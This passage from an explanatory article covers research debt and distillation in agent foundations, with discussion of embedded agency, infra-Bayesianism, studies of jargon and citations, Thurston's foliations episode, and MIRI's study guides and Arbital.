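# Research debt and distillation in agent foundations

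## What research debt, distillation and agent foundations are

Research debt is the extra work that falls on later readers when researchers publish ideas without good explanation, notation or digestion. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, set out the idea under that name and called the remedy distillation: reworking existing research so that other people can understand it. The product may be a blog post, a video, a course or a book. (Since 2022 people have argued over whether "distillation" is the right word for all of these.)

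Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents are and how they ought to reason and decide. An agent is anything that forms some picture of the world and acts on that picture to pursue goals. A small group of researchers works on these questions, many of them outside universities, and most of the work appears as posts on two linked public forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many of these researchers say the field's dense, idiosyncratic writing keeps newcomers out and that better explanations would help.

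### The question and some sample problems

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair, who leads a small research group called Dovetail, hopes for a mathematical account of agents, which the field still lacks. It would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies, or what the Church–Turing thesis did for computing when it specified what a mechanical procedure can achieve. He keeps a list of test cases for any proposed definition, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that holds water in, biological evolution, human beings and the entire universe. With a good theory, we could tell which of these are steering the world towards some outcome, and how strongly.

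*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the usual introduction to the difficulty. Its two authors were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent foundations began. The paper contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, he can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her own choices are among the facts about it.

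Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, provides a good theory for Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler worlds count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of the worlds it reasons about. Nobody has an equally good theory for Emmy.

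The five-and-ten problem is the clearest example of what goes wrong for her. An agent whose goal is money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Its program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten I get *y* dollars". It takes the five if it finds a proof with *x* larger than *y*, and otherwise it takes the ten.

If there is a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing", the agent finds it and takes the five. The sentence is then true. Its first half holds because the agent gets five dollars, and its second half holds because the agent does not take the ten, and logic counts an "if" sentence with a false condition as true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result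 in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the five, which means that more searching does not prevent the mistake.

A second problem comes from Emmy's size. Bayesian reasoning starts from a collection of hypotheses and rules out the ones that observations contradict. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about a world that contains her, so the true world is missing from her collection. This situation, called non-realizability, invalidates many of the guarantees that theorists have proved for Bayesian learners. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is one attempt to recover such guarantees.

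Another problem is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. An agent that builds such a successor to carry on its work has all the power in one sense, since it decides what to build, but as Demski and Garrabrant observe, the successor has all the power in another sense, since it is much more intelligent. Löb's theorem is again an obstacle, this time to one reasoning system consistently trusting a more powerful one. The successor, in turn, must learn the goals of a maker that is slower, inconsistent and possibly mistaken about what the world is made of.

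### A short history

Garrabrant divides MIRI's work on agent foundations into three eras and names each after a researcher: Eliezer Yudkowsky's from 2001 to 2013, Benya Fallenstein's from 2014 to 2016, and his own from 2017. Almost all the people changed from one era to the next. By his account, the emphasis moved from reflection (agents reasoning about themselves) to embeddedness and then to abstraction, while the target, agency in general, stayed roughly the same. John Wentworth, who works on a related programme, agrees that a general theory of agency lay behind all three eras but doubts that working it out was the main objective for most of that time. He points out that Yudkowsky's early essays are mostly about how human thinking fails and how to improve it.

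The turnover matters for research debt whoever is right about the aims, because when nearly everyone leaves between one phase and the next, the new researchers depend on what their predecessors wrote down.

In 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. Some of its former researchers have since regrouped at Resolution, a new organisation founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of statistical learning theory to AI. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced in 2026 that he, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue the work in the spirit of the old MIRI team. Their current projects include a theory of concepts, a study of trust and legitimacy, and a search for better foundations for game theory. Gillen refers readers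 to *Embedded Agency*, by then seven years old, for the motivation behind most of this work.

### Why the work appears on forums

Part of the reason is that journals have no obvious place for agent foundations research, since referees from mathematics or science have no familiar standard for judging it. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, puts the research somewhere between the two fields. Pure mathematicians may study any structure they like, and a referee can check the proof. In agent foundations, a correct theorem is worth little if its definitions miss what an agent is, and nobody has settled which definitions are right. A scientist would run an experiment, but Altair finds it hard to think of a relevant one because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and, in his view, present AI models do not show the phenomenon.

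The researchers also need journals less than academics do. When Altair wrote up his agenda, he was working alone, with no adviser or outside commitments to push him to finish a particular piece of work.

Some of them also think forums are a better place to do research. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Wei Dai traces his best ideas to mailing lists and forums, including updateless decision theory, which is roughly the view that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. He finds that commenting feels more like play than work and quickly shows him where his background knowledge is thin.

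This arrangement burdens people who arrive later. A reader who replied to Dai noted that two researchers can argue at length until they agree and leave a transcript that is little use to anyone else. Formal papers only partly solve this problem. Garrabrant thinks the process of turning ideas into papers is consistently biased towards whatever concerns AI most directly. He believes that *Embedded Agency* did not mention AI at all before it was edited.

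### Olah and Carter's argument

Olah and Carter wrote about research in general, with mathematics as their main example. They compare research to a mountain that each generation climbs and adds stones to, so the next generation has further to go. Researchers expect the climb to be hard and treat it as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter think much of that labour is avoidable, because really good tutorials, reviews and textbooks would make the climb easier, as staircases would.

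They compare research debt to technical debt, a programmer's term. A team can save time now by writing software quickly and untidily, but this causes trouble later, when somebody has to change the code. Researchers take on a similar debt when they publish an idea as soon as it works and then move on, though strangers repay most of it.

Olah and Carter name four forms of research debt. The most familiar is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and readers struggle through a bad one. Undigested ideas are still in the rough form in which someone first thought of them, without the right analogies and language. Bad abstractions and notation persist because a field tends to get stuck with its first formalism. Their examples are the convention that makes an object with extra electrons negative, and the number π, which they consider the wrong circle constant. Noise is the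 flood of papers with no easy way to filter or summarise them, and they believe experts mostly experience research debt in this form.

Of the four forms of research debt, noise probably affects agent foundations least. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a 2025 catalogue of AI-safety research, lists only 10 papers under agent foundations and 6 under the separate heading for Kosoy's programme. Poor exposition, undigested ideas and bad formalisms describe the field much better. A patient writer can repair poor exposition, but repairing an undigested idea or a bad formalism takes more work because someone has to change the idea itself.

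The essay centres on interpretive labour, the effort a reader spends to recover what a writer meant. Writers can do more of this work themselves or leave more of it to readers. When one person writes for many, the writer explains once, but every reader has to interpret the text separately. Olah and Carter extend this to a group of N researchers who all try to understand one another. Each spends a fixed effort *a* on explaining and an effort *b* on each colleague's work, so the effort per person grows like *a* + *b*N. At some group size this becomes too much, and people retreat into specialties.

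An example with invented numbers shows how that sets a ceiling. Suppose each researcher has 400 hours a year for writing and reading, spends 40 of them writing, and needs 10 hours to read each colleague's output. Each researcher can then keep up with at most 36 colleagues. If everyone spends 80 hours writing instead, and this halves the reading time to 5 hours per colleague, the ceiling rises to 64. With only eight colleagues, both approaches take 120 hours per researcher, so the extra time spent on clear writing saves many hours in a large field but few or none in a tiny one.

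Olah and Carter write that when people cannot explain an idea well, it is often a sign of incomplete understanding as well as poor presentation. A self-described outsider went further in the comments under Altair's 2025 post, arguing that the case for agent foundations is hard to communicate because the field does not make sense. He complained that virtually every LessWrong post explaining it had left him unsatisfied, although the posts came from different writers with different styles. He argued that a theory of agency that offers no insight into humans or present AI models gives no reason for confidence about future ones. Another commenter answered that thinking from first principles had produced Turing machines, information theory and much of Einstein's physics. The critic replied that those theories succeeded only because scientists then checked them against experiment.

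The exchange did not settle anything, but it shows that the idea of research debt applies only when there is something worth understanding behind a bad explanation. When there isn't, a competent distillation should make that clear.

Olah and Carter also warn that one person cannot clear research debt by writing a textbook, because no one person has the energy to polish every idea from scratch. They add that a field cannot hand distillation to less skilled non-experts, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and may take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They base both warnings on their own experience and offer no data. Agent foundations has since produced cases relevant to each warning, including textbook-style rewriting and hiring explainers.

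Few people do distillation, despite its value. Olah and Carter consider perverse incentives, such as the wish to make one's work look difficult, a real but secondary cause. They say plenty of people want to do the work but have no career path, nowhere to learn the craft and few role models. The underlying problem is that colleagues do not regard distillation as a real research contribution. Olah acknowledges that he benefited a great deal from informal support, but he calls it too unreliable to build a career on.

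### When an explanation pays for itself

The essay's one worked calculation uses Olah's average blog post, which had more than 100,000 readers. Saving each reader one second would save about 28 hours in total, which he and Carter round to 30. Almost no work in agent foundations can expect an audience that large, so the case for distillation there has to be made with smaller numbers.

Suppose an explanation takes *c* hours to produce and saves each of *n* readers *s* hours. It saves time overall when *n* × *s* exceeds *c*. A post that takes 10 hours to write and saves each reader 2 hours breaks even at 5 readers. With 100 readers, it saves them 200 hours in total, 20 times the hours spent writing it. With 3 readers, it saves them only 6 hours, and the writer would have done better to talk to them directly.

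Harder material takes longer to distil but also saves each reader more time. A guide to a difficult theory might take 200 hours, most of them spent learning the theory, and save each reader 20, so it would need 10 readers to break even. The hours also differ in value. If Olah and Carter are right that only people with deep understanding can distil well, the writer's time comes from the same few people who produce new results. If one specialist's hour is worth three of a newcomer's, the ten-hour post needs 15 readers instead of 5.

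The readership for agent foundations research appears to be small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff at active AI-safety organisations. Eight of them, a little over 1 per cent, work at agent-foundations organisations: five at Dovetail, two at Kosoy's group CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The eight exclude MIRI's ten staff, whom the table lists with 2024 as the year of closure. These figures are rough. Altair, in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, put his own group at two full-time equivalents for that year, and a tally of organisations misses independent researchers, a serious omission in this field. Still, Garrabrant's estimate for MIRI in its earlier years was also small, an average of about four publicly visible agent-foundations researchers over a decade.

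Suppose four of the eight want to learn a given theory. The ten-hour post saves them 8 hours in total, slightly less than it took to write, and the 200-hour guide saves them 80, far less than it took. If only present readers count, it is sensible for a specialist in a field of this size not to write the guide, and perverse incentives aren't needed to explain that choice.

Future entrants affect the calculation because *n* includes everyone who will read the explanation while it stays useful. If one new person takes up the theory each year, the ten-hour post breaks even after a year and the guide after six years. If five do, the guide breaks even in just over a year. The result therefore depends heavily on a forecast of how the field will grow.

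The signs are mixed. The *Field Growth Analysis* fits a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to the total number of technical AI-safety staff, which would double it in under four years, but agent foundations lost its largest employer over the same period. However, Gillen's team plans to recruit experienced researchers soon, followed by interns and junior staff. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports funding to start on this, with $108 million given outright and $52 million dependent on hiring and computing needs. Most of those people will presumably work on other kinds of alignment research, but they are a plausible second audience.

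An explanation also goes out of date, and it will have no later readers if the theory's inventors heavily revise or drop the theory. Gillen considers the work unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. In that case, an explanation that needs six years to save readers as much effort as it took to write may never do so.

The formula leaves out two benefits that could outweigh everything in it. It counts the hours saved by people who would have persevered anyway, but excludes the thousands of hours that might be contributed by someone who would otherwise have given up and instead becomes a researcher. It also leaves out what the writer gains. Altair calls explaining something to others a "superpowered" way to find gaps in one's own understanding, and if a distiller finds a real gap in a theory, the work may have been worth doing even if nobody reads it.

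### Four tests for a distillation

Hours saved are hard to observe, so judging actual attempts requires some public evidence. Olah and Carter don't propose any tests, so the four below are this reference's own.

- Readers grasp the idea. Good evidence would be a reader who restates it correctly or works a new example. Thanks and upvotes are weak evidence, since people can enjoy an explanation and come away with the wrong idea.
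- Specialists can use it in their own work, for instance by adopting its notation, building on its version of a proof, or sending collaborators to it in place of the original.
- Newcomers go on to do research. This matters most for the claim that bad writing keeps people out, and it is also the slowest to show and the hardest to attribute, because someone who read a guide and then joined the field might have joined without it.
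- Errors or possible simplifications in the original come to light. A distiller who has digested a theory should now and then find a false step, a needless assumption or a shorter proof.

A distillation can do well on one of these and badly on another. An illustrated introduction may give thousands of people a correct first idea of a problem but be of no use to anyone working on it. A rewritten proof may have only three readers, but if it reveals a mistake in the theorem, it may be more valuable than the introduction.

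## Does unclear writing keep newcomers out?

Unclear writing has driven capable readers away from at least one theory in agent foundations. Showing that it keeps the field small is much harder, because those readers also had other reasons to stay away and nearly all measurements of unclear writing's effects come from other subjects.

### Readers who gave up

The best-known complaint is about infra-Bayesianism. In March 2022, Abram Demski posted *[Closed] Job Offering*, an advertisement for someone to re-explain the theory. He had talked to several people who "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. He thought the theory very promising, but after working carefully through the first three posts and going back to his notes more than once, he still could not confidently apply its concepts in his own work.

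Demski had co-written the usual introduction to the problems that infra-Bayesianism addresses, so he was about as well prepared as a reader can be, and a newcomer would presumably have more trouble. But he doesn't say how many people he spoke to, and he was writing an advertisement, so he had to present the problem as serious.

One reader wrote in a reply that they had given up after four posts of the original series, not having realised that the posts were original research, explained more or less for the first time. The reader still could not say in words what an inframeasure, one of the theory's basic objects, is, and guessed that it might be a Bayesian model whose events are themselves Bayesian agents.

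Another commenter answered in a few paragraphs. The theory starts from sets of probability distributions, which represent beliefs that haven't been narrowed to a single distribution. The agent reasons as if the worst distribution in the set were the true one. The theory then generalises these sets to get a good rule for updating them on evidence. The commenter had forgotten why an agent can't simply update every distribution in the set. One of the theory's inventors explained that such an agent would make plans and then, after updating, prefer to do something else.

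Four posts had failed to get across a point that fits into a paragraph, which suggests that the presentation was at fault. A third commenter's experience supports this. As far as they could remember, a podcast episode about infra-Bayesianism was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on. But a podcast can leave out the proofs, and following one takes much less understanding than doing research.

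A commenter with a background in mathematics gave a more mixed account. He had once been excited about rigorous mathematical work on AI alignment and was still open to it. But he too had given up on the write-ups, and he could not tell whether the theory was worth his time without already knowing what it was about. He added that pay might matter for people in his position. He probably could not have said how much the unclear writing, his doubts about the value of the work and the pay each mattered.

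In 2025, an outsider complained that posts explaining agent foundations always left him unsatisfied. He had read them closely enough to quote their arguments and answer them at length. He added that most elegant mathematics never turns out to describe anything real, and asked why anyone in AI safety should give such work money or status. Clearer writing might have sharpened his disagreement, but it probably wouldn't have drawn him into the field.

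### Jargon, readability and citations

Researchers who measure the effects of unclear writing often use citation counts to estimate readership. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles about caves, which geologists, zoologists, ecologists and anthropologists all study using their own vocabularies. According to Kornei (2021), in *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?*, Martínez collected roughly 1,500 jargon terms from the glossaries of caving books and review articles, and Mammola wrote a program to calculate what share of each title and abstract consisted of those terms.

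Papers with a larger share of jargon received fewer citations. None of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title, and in almost all of them jargon made up less than 1 per cent of the abstract.

Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, tried something similar on 64,813 articles in philosophy, which is closer to agent foundations than cave science is. No single glossary covers philosophy, so he used the rarity of a word in ordinary English as a proxy for jargon. He also adjusted for age, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. After ten years, papers with simpler titles had about 0.92 more citations, which is about 14 per cent of the 6.45 average for papers of that age. Noichl describes this as a weekend project and asks others to check his statistics.

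He offers two explanations. A difficult title or abstract may turn readers away before they reach the paper, or rare words may just be a sign of a specialised topic, which interests few people however well anyone writes about it. He does not think his data can show which is right. The same ambiguity arises in agent foundations, where a post about inframeasures might have few readers because the word puts people off or because few people have any use for the concept.

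A commenter under Noichl's post pointed out that philosophers often give technical meanings to common words such as "free" and "physical", which creates an illusion of understanding. Agent foundations researchers do this too, with "agent", "trust" and "embedded". Noichl's method would rate such writing as easier than it is.

Other citation studies found the opposite. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (Weinberger et al., 2015) tested common writing advice on abstracts from eight scientific fields. Following half of the suggestions, including the most common ones about brevity and clarity, was associated with significantly fewer citations. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) reviews later studies, including one of 4.3 million articles, and reports that less readable abstracts generally receive more citations, though this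 varies somewhat by discipline. Kornei cites a similar result for grants from David Markowitz's analysis of nearly 20,000 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, in which abstracts with fewer common words tended to win more money.

The most recent large study gives some support to both sides. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) scored the abstracts of 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its main measure, Flesch Reading Ease, is higher for text with shorter sentences and words. Within each year, the most cited tenth of papers scored on average 2.1 points higher than the least cited tenth, a small difference in favour of clear writing.

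Over the whole period from 1987 to 2024, however, the average readability score of abstracts fell from about 24 to about 13, while the conference grew from fewer than 100 accepted papers a year to about 4,500. Harder abstracts did not stop people from entering machine learning. Perhaps the field would have grown faster with better prose. But it also offered programs that a beginner could run and plenty of jobs, which gave newcomers reasons to put up with the writing.

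None of these studies can show that unclear writing causes researchers to lose readers. Well-written papers also differ from badly written ones in topic, quality and who wrote them, and any of these could affect citations. In addition, citations come from researchers who stayed long enough to publish, so the data omit anyone who read two pages and took up another subject, which is the kind of newcomer the claim is about.

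### An experiment with edited papers

To isolate the effect of writing, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, had two professional editors revise 30 papers by economics PhD students at New Zealand universities without changing the research. The editors spent a total of six hours on each paper. One improved the structure and the other polished the sentences, and they focused mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. The editors had no training in economics, so the students checked that the edited versions kept their original meaning.

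Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five in the original version and five in the edited one. No economist saw both versions of the same paper or knew that some of the papers had been edited. A separate panel of 18 writing experts rated the edited versions 1.22 points better written on an 11-point scale.

The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher for overall quality on a similar scale. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59 per cent. The 15 papers that were badly written at first gained the most, about 11 points, but the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

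This is the best evidence that clear writing changes how experts receive research. The median economist spent four and a half minutes on each paper, about as long as a newcomer might give a forum post before deciding whether to continue. If six hours of editing can raise an expert's opinion of a paper after such a short read, a bad first page could easily drive some readers away from an unfamiliar theory.

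The economists in the experiment were judging research in their own discipline, so they did not have to learn a new one, as newcomers do. Of the 30 papers, 28 were empirical, so the results are weak evidence about readers of abstract theory. Freeling and colleagues (2021), whom Feld and colleagues cite, ran an experiment closer to the newcomer's situation. They found that undergraduates understood scientific abstracts better after the researchers had improved the writing.

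One contrary result comes from 1980, when J. Scott Armstrong altered the writing in the conclusions of four management papers and found that experts thought less of the clearer versions. Feld and colleagues give good reasons to prefer their own result, since they used more papers, tested whole papers instead of only conclusions, and had professionals do the editing. Even so, Armstrong's finding fits the suspicion that difficult prose sometimes impresses people.

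The editing also had little effect on the introductions' scores on the kind of readability formula that most of the citation studies rely on. Their reading level fell from grade 15.3 to grade 14.7, a small change compared with the improvement the writing experts saw. Readability formulas evidently miss much of what makes writing clear, so the citation studies don't deserve much confidence, whether their findings are favourable or unfavourable.

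Nor would six hours of editing have solved Demski's problem, since the editors in New Zealand left the ideas as they found them.

### How foliations lost its researchers

Newcomers stopped entering one field of mathematics, the study of foliations, and people blamed William Thurston. A foliation divides a space into layers, like the pages of a book. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston recalls that several groups of mathematicians were already focusing on foliations when he began studying them as a graduate student. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems, including one that settled which spaces have a foliation. He published the most important ones and built up a backlog of unpublished results.

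Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians told Thurston that they were advising others to avoid it, or getting that advice themselves, because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped taking it up, and he soon moved to other topics too.

Thurston attributes mathematicians' departure from foliation theory to two causes other than a lack of remaining problems. The first was his own writing. His papers recorded the final reasoning and conclusions in a formidable style and relied on readers sharing his background, which few did because the subject was young and drew on many parts of mathematics. They also included cryptic remarks, such as a mention of the "helical wobble of a foliation", that most readers could not decipher. He thinks the difficulty of learning the proofs of the key theorems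 discouraged many students and mathematicians.

The other cause was credit. Thurston had assumed people wanted answers, but he came to think they wanted to understand the subject themselves and prove their own theorems. His rapid progress seemed to leave them no theorems to prove.

*W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) adds that a whole group of mathematicians had misunderstood the state of the subject. In the introduction to his 1976 paper, which had supposedly completed the subject, Thurston called for further work, particularly using his predecessors' geometrical methods, because his own made the foliations hard to picture. G. Meigniez has recently returned to Thurston's ideas and obtained unexpected results, so the subject was not exhausted. A clear survey of the open problems might have corrected the rumour that it was finished.

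Thurston worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary space up close. He wrote notes for a graduate course and tried to convey in them how he actually thought. He eventually mailed them to about 1,200 people. He gave talks to audiences from several branches of mathematics and focused on the background they lacked. He was also slow to publish everything he could prove, which left theorems for other people to claim. By 1994 the subject was thriving.

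The contrast doesn't show how much the writing mattered, because Thurston also changed how he handled credit, and he was working in a different subject at a later stage of his career. The new notes weren't easy either. Readers told him that they were beautiful, but that a seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. Those readers persisted. They could see why the work was interesting, and they had colleagues to work through it with.

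### Other reasons to stay away

Difficult mathematics may also keep newcomers out, but it is probably not the main obstacle. Demski's advertisement asked for someone who could handle topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and no blog post will teach a beginner all of that. But the mathematician who replied to Demski already had the training and still did not get through.

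In another reply, a reader compared infra-Bayesianism with logical induction, an earlier theory of how to reason about mathematical facts that one has not yet proved. He did not understand, or had forgotten, several technical points in the logical induction paper, but said the short version or a talk was enough to grasp the main idea. He wanted something similar for infra-Bayesianism, a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages. Hard mathematics therefore limits how many people can contribute to a theory, but many more can still learn what the theory is for.

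Thurston's experience also suggests that difficulty depends on the audience. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts and slow to explain to topologists, so no single explanation would have served both groups well.

Readers may also stay away because they doubt that the work is valuable. This best explains the 2025 critic, who understood the case for agent foundations and rejected it. It only partly explains the mathematician, who could not follow the theory well enough to judge it. A clear explanation of what the theory achieves would help someone like him decide, but he might decide against it. Better writing can therefore be useful even when it doesn't attract newcomers, because it can reduce the number of people who persevere with a weak theory.

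A third possibility is that jobs, mentors and feedback are scarcer than explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 able people look at a theory each year, a quarter of them get through the write-up, and half of those decide that the work is worth doing. That produces five candidates. A better write-up that doubles the number who get through would produce ten. This would add no entrants if the field has room for only two, but would raise the number from five to eight if it has room for eight.

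Agent foundations has probably been closer to the first situation than to the second, since its active organisations have about eight full-time-equivalent staff. The replies to Demski also fit this. One person, who wrote that the position could be the perfect job if a postdoctoral contract ran out that August, was already interested and seems mainly to have needed a salary. Newcomers can work independently, since anyone may post on the forums, but it is a lonely way to begin. Thurston observes that most mathematicians, even when they are making progress, have trouble staying excited about a subject without colleagues who share the excitement.

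Universities could provide some of the missing posts and supervisors, but one view in a 2023 dialogue about the future of agent foundations was that the field's name and style put academics off. If so, the problem is one of communication, but explaining individual theorems more clearly would not fix it. Researchers would have to present the whole subject in terms that a mathematics or computer-science department recognises.

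The last alternative is that newcomers learn more by working out the foundations themselves, in which case a good explanation might do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to this view in a forum exchange about his proposal to augment human intelligence and leave AI alignment to the augmented people. When Vanessa Kosoy asked how he expected them to solve it, he replied that he had guesses, but that "any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder".

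Yudkowsky was talking about hypothetical augmented people, so the remark is not quite advice to beginners. A reader still objected that this attitude harmed agent foundations, and said he knew of no science that had developed by making each newcomer rebuild its foundations. He wrote that many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics or general relativity, but did useful work once somebody had given them the foundations. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky's hints might be worthless, or dangerous to share.

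A defender answered that Yudkowsky had already published more than a million words on his approach. Someone else then asked whether anybody had read them all and learned from them how he would tackle the problem. The defender's best example was Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher. But the defender could not say how much Soares had learned from the writing, how much from working directly with Yudkowsky and how much from thinking about the problem on his own.

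The objector's point about physics seems right as far as it goes. The ability to create a subject is different from the ability to extend it, and a field open only to people with the first ability will be very small. Struggling with a problem alone does have advantages. Thurston's mathematical education was independent and idiosyncratic, and he says the private mental models he developed were often a great help in his research. But they were also foreign to most of the mathematicians he talked to, so a thought that was short in his head could take a very long time to convey. If every newcomer to agent foundations learned this way, each would arrive with private mental models that somebody else would have to translate.

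## MIRI's own explanations: study guides, Arbital and Embedded Agency

MIRI's researchers made three large attempts to explain their own work. They published reading lists for people who wanted to join them, Yudkowsky helped found Arbital, a website for explanations, and Demski and Garrabrant wrote and illustrated *Embedded Agency*. *Embedded Agency* is the least outdated of the three, partly because it mostly describes unsolved problems, which go out of date more slowly than a list of recent papers.

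### The research guide

An early list by Louie Helm recommended courses for mathematicians who wanted to work at MIRI. Nate Soares wrote that the list had started him on the path to his research job there, and a little over a year later he wrote its replacement. When MIRI announced the new guide, it promised to update it regularly as new lines of research opened up.

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares starts readers on set theory, computability and probability, recommending a textbook and specific chapters for each. He then covers six research topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection (how to trust an agent too intelligent to predict), corrigibility (how to build an AI system that accepts correction) and value learning. For each topic, he explains the problem in a few paragraphs and lists papers in a suggested order.

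He intended readers to learn the basics and then study in depth one topic that interested them, skipping anything they already knew, rather than work through the guide from beginning to end. He then wanted them to find an open problem on MIRI's research forum and solve it.

Some of his short explanations work well. To show what is missing from decision theory, he writes a toy universe as a computer program containing an agent that can take one of three actions. The agent takes the second action because, according to its internal map, that leads to the best outcome. The map is wrong, and under the rules of the universe the third action is best. The mistake is obvious from outside. But the agent is a fixed part of a fixed program and can only ever output the second action, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what "would have happened" if it had output the third.

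The reading lists are much harder to work through. For logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, Soares suggests the opening chapters of one probability textbook, four chapters of another and then five papers. He warns that posts on the research forum can be opaque because contributors write them for colleagues who already share their assumptions. He also says that most of the further technical reports on Vingean reflection don't explain their motivations well. Both problems are examples of research debt, which a reading list does little to reduce. Soares had written walkthroughs for two of the harder papers, but newcomers still had to do all the interpretive labour for most of the others.

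MIRI did not keep its promise of regular updates. Between mid-2015 and March 2019, its staff replaced two textbooks on the list, added four other works and removed an anthology. A researcher who joined in 2015 said the list had hardly changed since before he arrived. The section on logical uncertainty still states that no formal theory of the subject exists. It lists five older papers but omits logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016 and which became MIRI's main attempt at such a theory.

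MIRI dealt with the problem by adding notes at the top. In the March 2019 note, it recommends *Embedded Agency* as an introduction and Demski's *Alignment Research Field Guide* for general advice, which the MIRI team wrote for its local study groups. It also quotes Garrabrant on which mathematics to learn. He gives two answers, the introductory class in every subfield and enough mathematics to understand all the fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a function must leave some point unchanged. He considers these answers nearly the same because such theorems appear all over mathematics, and he wrote a set of exercises on them. In a June 2022 note, MIRI lists newer resources and says it is hiring less.

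Erik Istre, who trained academically in the foundations of mathematics, compared agent foundations to a mountain range. In his view, newcomers were given a map of the whole range, told to reach the top and wished "good luck". He wanted to give them instead the easiest trails for their own skills and background, along with ways to test what they had learned, so that they would always know where to go next. He began with MIRI's agenda because it suited his training, and planned to extend the path to machine learning later.

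Istre acknowledged that what he had published so far was mostly a sketch of one part. He does not seem to have finished it, and MIRI never added it to the guide. His complaint was fair, but study paths for different backgrounds take more upkeep than the reading list, which MIRI was barely maintaining. Somebody has to decide what a logician can skip and what a programmer must learn first, then revise those decisions as the research changes.

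### How Arbital worked

Arbital was an attempt to build such trails with software. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2014 to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who declined after looking into earlier projects for organising knowledge and finding that nearly all of them had failed. He changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code.

Each Arbital page explained one concept and was short because its author could assume readers knew certain other concepts, which the author listed as requisites. In the example on Arbital's help page, a page about integrals has the page about derivatives as a requisite. Readers could mark a page as understood, and the site used this to check whether they were ready for another page. It could then arrange what Arbital called a path, a linear sequence of pages tailored to teach a particular user a given concept.

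A page could also have several versions, called lenses, which explained the same concept from different perspectives or with different prerequisites. One reader remembered lenses for machine-learning programmers, professors of decision theory and ordinary people. Lenses would have helped with Thurston's difficulty in explaining one proof to both topologists and analysts.

Arbital was meant to let a writer explain a concept once, on a page that many paths could use. Andreev found these modular explanations very hard to write, and even harder to string together into a coherent sequence. Unlike a textbook author, who knows what the previous chapter contained, an Arbital author had to write for readers who might arrive from several different pages. The team spent a long time trying to make about 30 pages work together, and Andreev later thought it should have settled for less.

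### What people wrote there

Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly on AI alignment. The team feared that a site about one subject and largely by one author would never be widely accepted, so in 2016 it turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, and Soares wrote one to logarithms.

Many people admired the guide to Bayes' rule. One reader who had given up on understanding the rule learned from the guide how to reason with it, and so did the reader's daughter. Andreev could not tell whether the guide succeeded because of Arbital's format or Yudkowsky's writing.

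Specialists used some of the pages too. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant cite six of them, all by Yudkowsky. One, on decision theory, gives his argument that an agent with coherent decisions must act as if it had a consistent utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. They cite it for the point that a Bayesian never accepts a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Another is about how an agent should recognise the things it values when its model of the world changes. They refer readers to a MIRI technical report, rather than to one of these pages, for Löb's theorem, the piece of logic behind the five-and-ten problem.

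### Why Arbital stopped

Andreev published a frank account of Arbital's failure while he was closing the company. At its height, the site had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. MIRI received a private version of the site at the end of 2015, but for many months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it.

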